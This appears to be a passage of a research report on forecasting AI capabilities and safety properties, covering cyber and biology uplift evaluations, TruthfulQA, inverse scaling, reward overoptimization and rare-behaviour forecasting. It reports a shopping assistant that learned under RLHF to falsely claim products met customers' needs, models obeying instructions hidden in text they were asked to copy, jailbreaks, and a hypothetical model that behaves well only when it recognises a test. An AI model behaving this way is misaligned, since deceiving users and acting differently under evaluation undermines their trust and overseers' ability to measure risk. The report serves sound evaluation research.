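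Cheap proxy tests come closer to measuring the danger. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company runs automated tests first and studies a model more closely if it scores above a preset level. These tests still rely on step three, from test to real use, but a low score is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that fails tests easier than the real task probably can't do the real task, provided the testers drew out its best performance, whereas a model that passes may or may not be able to do it.

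In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this, but it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

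### Cyber time horizons

Several groups have applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking tasks. Their doubling times differ by more than a factor of two:

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Previous five years | 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | – | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
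| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR's software tasks, as AISI calculates it | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The first row comes from Peters (2025), who ran models on five existing benchmarks. The Lyptus figures come from a study with ten professional security experts, summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The estimates that cover only recent models agree fairly well with each other and with the software trend, which is to be expected because offensive cyber work consists largely of reading and writing code.

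Time horizons are harder to compare across domains than their growth rates. In the Lyptus study, Claude Opus 4.6 and another model had horizons of about three hours at 50% success, while METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on software. That gap is two doublings, or about nine months of progress. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, and the two groups used different tasks and budgets.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* bases its figures on tasks that take experts up to 12 hours. The institute timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It measures the horizon at 80% success, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The evidence is much weaker for long tasks, since only six last eight hours or more.

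Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did far better than either of AISI's trends implied. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limit. AISI doesn't know whether the two models reflect a faster trend or a single jump.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the resulting scores understate what they can do, and an attacker with more money would not keep to it. The scores can therefore be used to measure a trend but not to rule out a danger.

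### Forecasts that ran behind

Projections of cyber capability have mostly been too low. Peters found a time horizon of six minutes in June 2025. If it had doubled every five months, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, but the Lyptus study measured three hours. Part of this tenfold difference comes from the methods. Peters used single-shot runs and later listed them as a limitation, whereas Lyptus gave models two million tokens per task. AISI's eight-month doubling time also proved too slow within a few months, although AISI says its fitted curves are not predictions.

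The latest surprise came from AISI's cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

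Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached the Critical level.

The scoring could produce much of the apparent break in the curve, from no successes to complete success. A range counts as solved only if the model gets through every stage, so a moderate gain in reliability at each stage can produce such a jump, as in the 20-step example earlier. Counting completed stages would have given more warning than counting solved ranges.

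Zero Energy still differs greatly from a real company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main limits. The network was small, with no real users, and no person or AI responded to the attack while it was under way. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of what the public versions will do. However, AISI thinks larger budgets or a human partner could improve the results.

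Some researchers try to estimate what benchmark scores imply about real harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) collected estimates from human experts, and from language models simulating experts, of what given scores on two cyber benchmarks would mean for each factor in a set of attack scenarios, then combined them in a simulation. The results suggest that attacks would be faster and more effective and would reach more targets. This method makes the inference from benchmark scores to real harm explicit, so others can dispute each number, but the numbers are still judgments rather than observations of attacks.

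A developer can restrict access to its own model, but similar abilities soon appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity, was four months behind the leading closed models on short tasks and seven months behind on AISI's cyber ranges. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders therefore have perhaps half a year from the first sign of a capability in a closed model until it becomes widely available.

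### Expert scores on biology tests

In biology, models overtook experts on written tests earlier. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers practical problems in virology experiments. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on the test's questions in their own specialties. On AISI's own questions, biologists with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%, and AISI reports that models have since far surpassed them.

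A model can outscore experts on a virology test and still get most of the questions wrong. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 virology questions that need no images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies exactly the true ones. On questions with five statements, someone with a 73% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others, would score 21%. At 85% per statement the score would be 44%, so a modest advantage in knowledge can produce a much higher score.

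These tests also measure what the model knows, whereas the danger depends on what a person can do with its help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult written and programming tasks in biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could have. The written tasks had only ten participants, who alternated between working with and without AI.

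### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether help from language models carries over to physical work. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

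Three of the tasks made up the core of the process, and only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely.

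| | Written and programming tasks | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours per task | Eight weeks |
| Estimated effect of AI | 4.16 times as accurate | 1.4 times as likely to succeed |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The studies used models of about the same age, so the difference cannot be explained by one study having better models. But accuracy and task success are different measures, so a ratio of one cannot be converted into a ratio of the other.

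AI may still have helped people in the trial. So few of them finished the core tasks that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But the trial is strong evidence against forecasters' predictions that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished instead of 4. The forecasters' error here was the opposite of the one in cybersecurity, where they expected too little.

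The result may have been weak because laboratory work depends on manual skills that text cannot teach. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But growing cells, which also takes manual skill, was much easier than the researchers had expected. Participants had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials and novices could not spot the errors.

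Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' conversations and also found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. In their comparison, the advice became more accurate from mid-2025 into 2026. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, a trial with current models could find a bigger effect. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since models and people's skill at using them are both improving. They also caution that the result could overstate the risk, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project.

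Complete plans are still difficult for newer models, even on paper. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan routine DNA assembly from start to finish. The best, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that asked for a full protocol, and 14 of the 50 remained unsolved after ten attempts. The failures were mostly errors that an experienced biologist would catch by checking the plan, and they rarely came from missing knowledge.

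Even a reliable measure of how much AI helps in the laboratory would not show how much it raises the risk of actual harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood, not a fivefold rise. Their forecast may be no better than the ones they made about the trial.

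### What a general score can warn of

GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run but failed nearly three-quarters of the protocol tasks in biology. A single capability score for the model could not have shown both results. One likely reason is that a model attacking a network gets feedback within seconds and can try again, while a plan for an experiment may take days to test.

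For cybersecurity, a general score or a software time horizon is still a useful early warning. The software trend has a similar slope to the cyber trend, and in the transcript study described earlier, coding predicted cyber ability almost as well as cyber tasks did. Neither can measure success against defenders who notice an attack and respond, so AISI plans to add active defences to its tests.

For biology, general scores and knowledge tests were most useful while models still failed them, because a model that failed was unlikely to give serious help. Now that models outscore experts, only studies of people doing laboratory work can show how much models help, and these studies are slow. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. Evaluators can at least use a rising general score to decide when to begin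 the next trial, without waiting for the results of the last one.

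## Truthfulness, robustness and misbehaviour as models grow

How much harm a capable model does depends partly on how it behaves, such as whether it tells the truth and refuses dangerous requests. Developers would like to forecast these safety properties the way they forecast loss. Amodei expected abilities to grow with scale, but has said that values are not guaranteed to emerge with it. Some safety properties have followed smooth curves, while others have changed direction within a few years.

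### TruthfulQA and its reversal

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They expected larger language models to do worse, because a model trained to predict internet text learns to repeat what people write, including their mistakes, and a larger model predicts the text better. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 model answered that the mirror would shatter, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

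| GPT-3 model size | True answers | Informative answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

A human participant gave true answers 94% of the time. The test counts "no comment" as true, so the smallest model scored well partly because it gave uninformative answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall overall as models grew.

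The choice of questions also steepened the decline. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of them by discarding any that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right. On the other 380, the average truth score fell from 0.38 to 0.26 across the three smaller models, then rose to 0.28 for the largest. Imitation still seems to be a cause of the decline. A separate family of models, which was not used to choose the questions, showed a similar pattern, and larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with almost the same wording.

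On a straight line drawn through the results for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models, the share of true answers falls by about 6 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Extending that line gives 14% true answers for a model ten times as large as GPT-3, and none at about 360 trillion parameters. Lin and colleagues did not make this forecast, but they thought that training models on something other than imitation would improve truthfulness more than making them larger.

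They later tested newer models on a multiple-choice version. Scores rose again at the largest sizes, but very slowly. Extending the line for OpenAI's InstructGPT gave only 48% at 10^20 parameters, more than 500 million times as many as GPT-3 has. They expected faster progress in practice and warned that each line was based on three data points.

Progress was much faster, largely because of post-training, the training that follows the text-prediction stage. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before RLHF, but much better after it.

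By 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on a new two-choice version of TruthfulQA, according to *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a post by the test's creators. They also report that scores now seem to rise with model size even in base models, which have had no post-training. But base models still do substantially worse than chat models of similar general ability.

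TruthfulQA's creators made a new version of its multiple-choice test because several wrong options in the old one were often paraphrases of one another, which made the right option stand out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could score 79.6% on the old version without access to the question. Models scored about the same on both versions, so this flaw probably doesn't explain much of their improvement.

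### Tasks on which larger models did worse

TruthfulQA is an example of inverse scaling, where performance falls as models grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a contest to find more examples, described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11 after testing them on models whose training compute covered five orders of magnitude.

In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was a good decision. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and earns $5. The bet was bad because it loses $46.70 on average. The prompt begins with ten worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The examples are correct, but they also fit the simpler rule that a bet is good if it paid off.

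Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tried the tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. The table gives accuracy on three of them:

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging bets (Hindsight Neglect) | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
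| Copying text that contains an error | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Using a redefined symbol | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |

On the betting task, the smallest model scored close to the 50% that guessing would give. The next model did much worse than guessing, probably because it had picked up the simpler rule. The largest could work out which bets were worth taking. A straight line through the first two results, plotted against the logarithm of model size, reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters.

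Performance followed a U-shape like this one on six of the 11 tasks, still got steadily worse on four and improved throughout on one. Adding one worked example to the prompt made all four declining tasks U-shaped or flat. Problems can remain despite a U-shape, though, as the largest model was still worse than the smallest at copying text that contained an error.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. Another contest task tells the model to copy or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. Models improved until training compute reached about 10^21 operations, then got worse because they began to obey the instructions in the text. Obeying such instructions is a security problem for any system that reads material from strangers, and someone who had seen only the early improvement would have expected the problem to go away. A broken power law can describe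 this kind of reversal, but only once the measurements reach it.

Participants were looking for such reversals, so the contest shows that they happen but not how common they are. McKenzie and colleagues gave no first or second prizes, partly because many of the tasks did not clearly show serious real-world consequences.

### Safety scores and general capability

In *Safetywashing*, a broader study, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which safety scores rise with general ability. They collected the scores of dozens of models on 12 capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which captured 71% of the variation among chat models, as a capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. On every safety test, a higher score meant safer behaviour.

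| Safety property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Knowing how likely its answers are to be right | 0.20 |
| Resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding power-seeking in text games | −0.46 |
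| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they examined largely measured general capability. They warn that a developer could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress in safety, which they call safetywashing. More capable models were better at recognising what is right but more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

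The result can depend on how researchers score a property. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Suppose that model A gets 60% of questions right and always states 60% confidence, while model B gets 95% right and always states 100%. Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is overconfident. But the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, a form of the Brier score, is 0.24 for A and 0.05 for B, so the overconfident model scores better. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone.

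These correlations, like those between abilities, do not show what will happen as models grow. In 2021 larger GPT-3 models were less truthful, but by 2024 more capable chat models were more truthful. TruthfulQA's creators attribute part of the newer correlation to post-training for truthfulness. If developers stopped training for it, the correlation could weaken.

### Different effects from similar training

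Post-training can improve a safety property in some models and worsen it in others. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that RLHF consistently lowered TruthfulQA accuracy in the models it tested, whereas OpenAI found that it raised GPT-4's accuracy. Most of the decline came from fine-tuning on example answers, before the reinforcement learning began.

*TruthRL* (2025) suggests how such fine-tuning can do harm. Training a model on correct answers made it right more often, but also made it invent more answers. If the training set includes facts the model doesn't know, the model may learn to answer whether or not it knows. Training that rewarded truthfulness led to fewer invented answers.

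GPT-4 also lost something in post-training. The base model was well calibrated, but according to OpenAI, post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

Loss curves are smooth partly because developers train every model on the curve on the same task, predicting text. Safety properties depend heavily on later training, which developers change from one model to the next. A plot of truthfulness against compute therefore mixes the effects of size and these training changes.

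### Robustness to deliberate attacks

When researchers keep the training method fixed, some safety properties follow smooth curves. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied image classifiers under attack. The attacker changes each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 to make the classifier give a wrong answer. On CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the best classifiers are almost perfect on normal images, but before this study they had reached only 71% accuracy on altered ones.

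The usual defence is to train on altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues did this with models of 6 to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million computer-generated pictures. They fitted the Chinchilla formula, with extra terms for the quality of the pictures:

loss = A/N^a + B′/D^b + E′

N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures. B′ and the floor E′ both fall as the pictures become more realistic. The fitted curve also predicted results for sets of pictures left out of the fit. It helped the team find more efficient settings, and they raised the record to 74%.

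The same curve levels off at about 90%. In a small test, people also got about 90% of the altered images right. On the rest, the attack had changed the picture so much that the official label no longer fitted. The human test is a valuable check because a limit estimated from a curve alone is often unreliable. If the limit is right, no system can score much above 90% unless the attack changes.

The compute estimate is much less certain. Reaching human level would take about 10^30 operations, 2,000 times as many as xAI used for Grok 4. The team's best model used a little over 10^21, so the curve has to hold over a nearly billionfold increase in compute. By comparison, the loss forecast for GPT-4 covered a 10,000-fold increase.

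Language models' resistance to misuse seems to depend more on safety training than on size. In tests by Ren and colleagues, more capable models handled misspelt or reworded text better, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's safety training made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, though jailbreaks still worked.

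The share of harmful requests that get through also depends on how many times an attacker tries, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) cites earlier work showing that this relationship is predictable. A developer can therefore estimate how well a given model will resist an attacker who makes more attempts, but cannot use this to predict how well the next model will resist.

### Over-optimizing a learned reward

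Researchers can predict one failure of RLHF fairly well. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model trained against it for too long learns to exploit its errors. The measured reward keeps rising while the true reward starts to fall.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. The researchers trained a second reward model on its judgments, optimized language models against the second one, and checked the results with the first. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed this formula:

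R = d·(α − β·log d)

R is the gain in true reward, and d measures how far the model's output has moved from where it started. d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the reward model.

With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the true reward peaks at 3.1 when d is 10.3 and returns to zero when d is 28. The curve is smooth, but anyone who extended its early part would miss the fall. Small errors in estimating β do little harm. A developer who estimated it as 0.27 would expect the peak at d = 14.9, and would lose only 9% of the best possible gain by stopping there.

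The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a developer can forecast the peak for a larger one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study found no such clear law for the amount of preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, although a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well.

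Outside such experiments, developers have no gold-standard model for detecting when the true reward starts to fall. In *RLHS* (2025), users' satisfaction ratings and the real value of a shopping assistant's advice diverged as RLHF continued. The assistant learned to claim falsely that a product met the customer's needs, for example that it had 8K resolution. Its advice improved when raters considered how a purchase would turn out.

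### Rare behaviour

Some misbehaviour is too rare to appear in ordinary tests. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 requests, a test with 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of catching it. Ten million requests from users would produce about 100 cases.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* gets more information from a small test by estimating each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, even when the behaviour does not occur. The forecast extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. Suppose the highest is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts, and one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. If the pattern continues, ten million prompts will include one that produces the behaviour one time in ten.

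This extrapolates from a few requests to many for one finished model, so changes in training between models cannot affect it. It assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. An attacker who searches for the worst prompt would find it sooner than the extrapolation predicts.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The total amount of misbehaviour may matter less than its kind. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into two parts:

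error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes. If the right answer is 100, a model that always outputs 110 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The paper compares failures from variance to industrial accidents, whereas failures from bias look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

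The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence" and examines how it changes with model size and task complexity. In its simplified test environment, variance became the larger part of the error as models grew. That would be partly good news, because a smaller share of failures would come from models consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even as total error falls. If bias² falls from 90 to 9 and variance from 10 to 5, total error falls by 86% while incoherence rises from 10% to 36%. A forecast of the total error rate alone would not show whether the remaining failures were accidents or something more systematic.

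### Models that recognise a test

All these forecasts depend on a model behaving in tests as it does in real use. This may become less likely as models grow, because more capable models may be better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, evaluators measure a rate of 8%. If a later version recognises 90% of tests, they measure 1%. This looks like a large improvement, although the model's behaviour in real use has not changed.

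McKenzie and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023. They wrote that nobody had yet found such behaviour, probably in part because the models of the time were poor at working out when someone was monitoring them. The lack of examples in 2023 is therefore little reassurance about the far more capable models of 2026.
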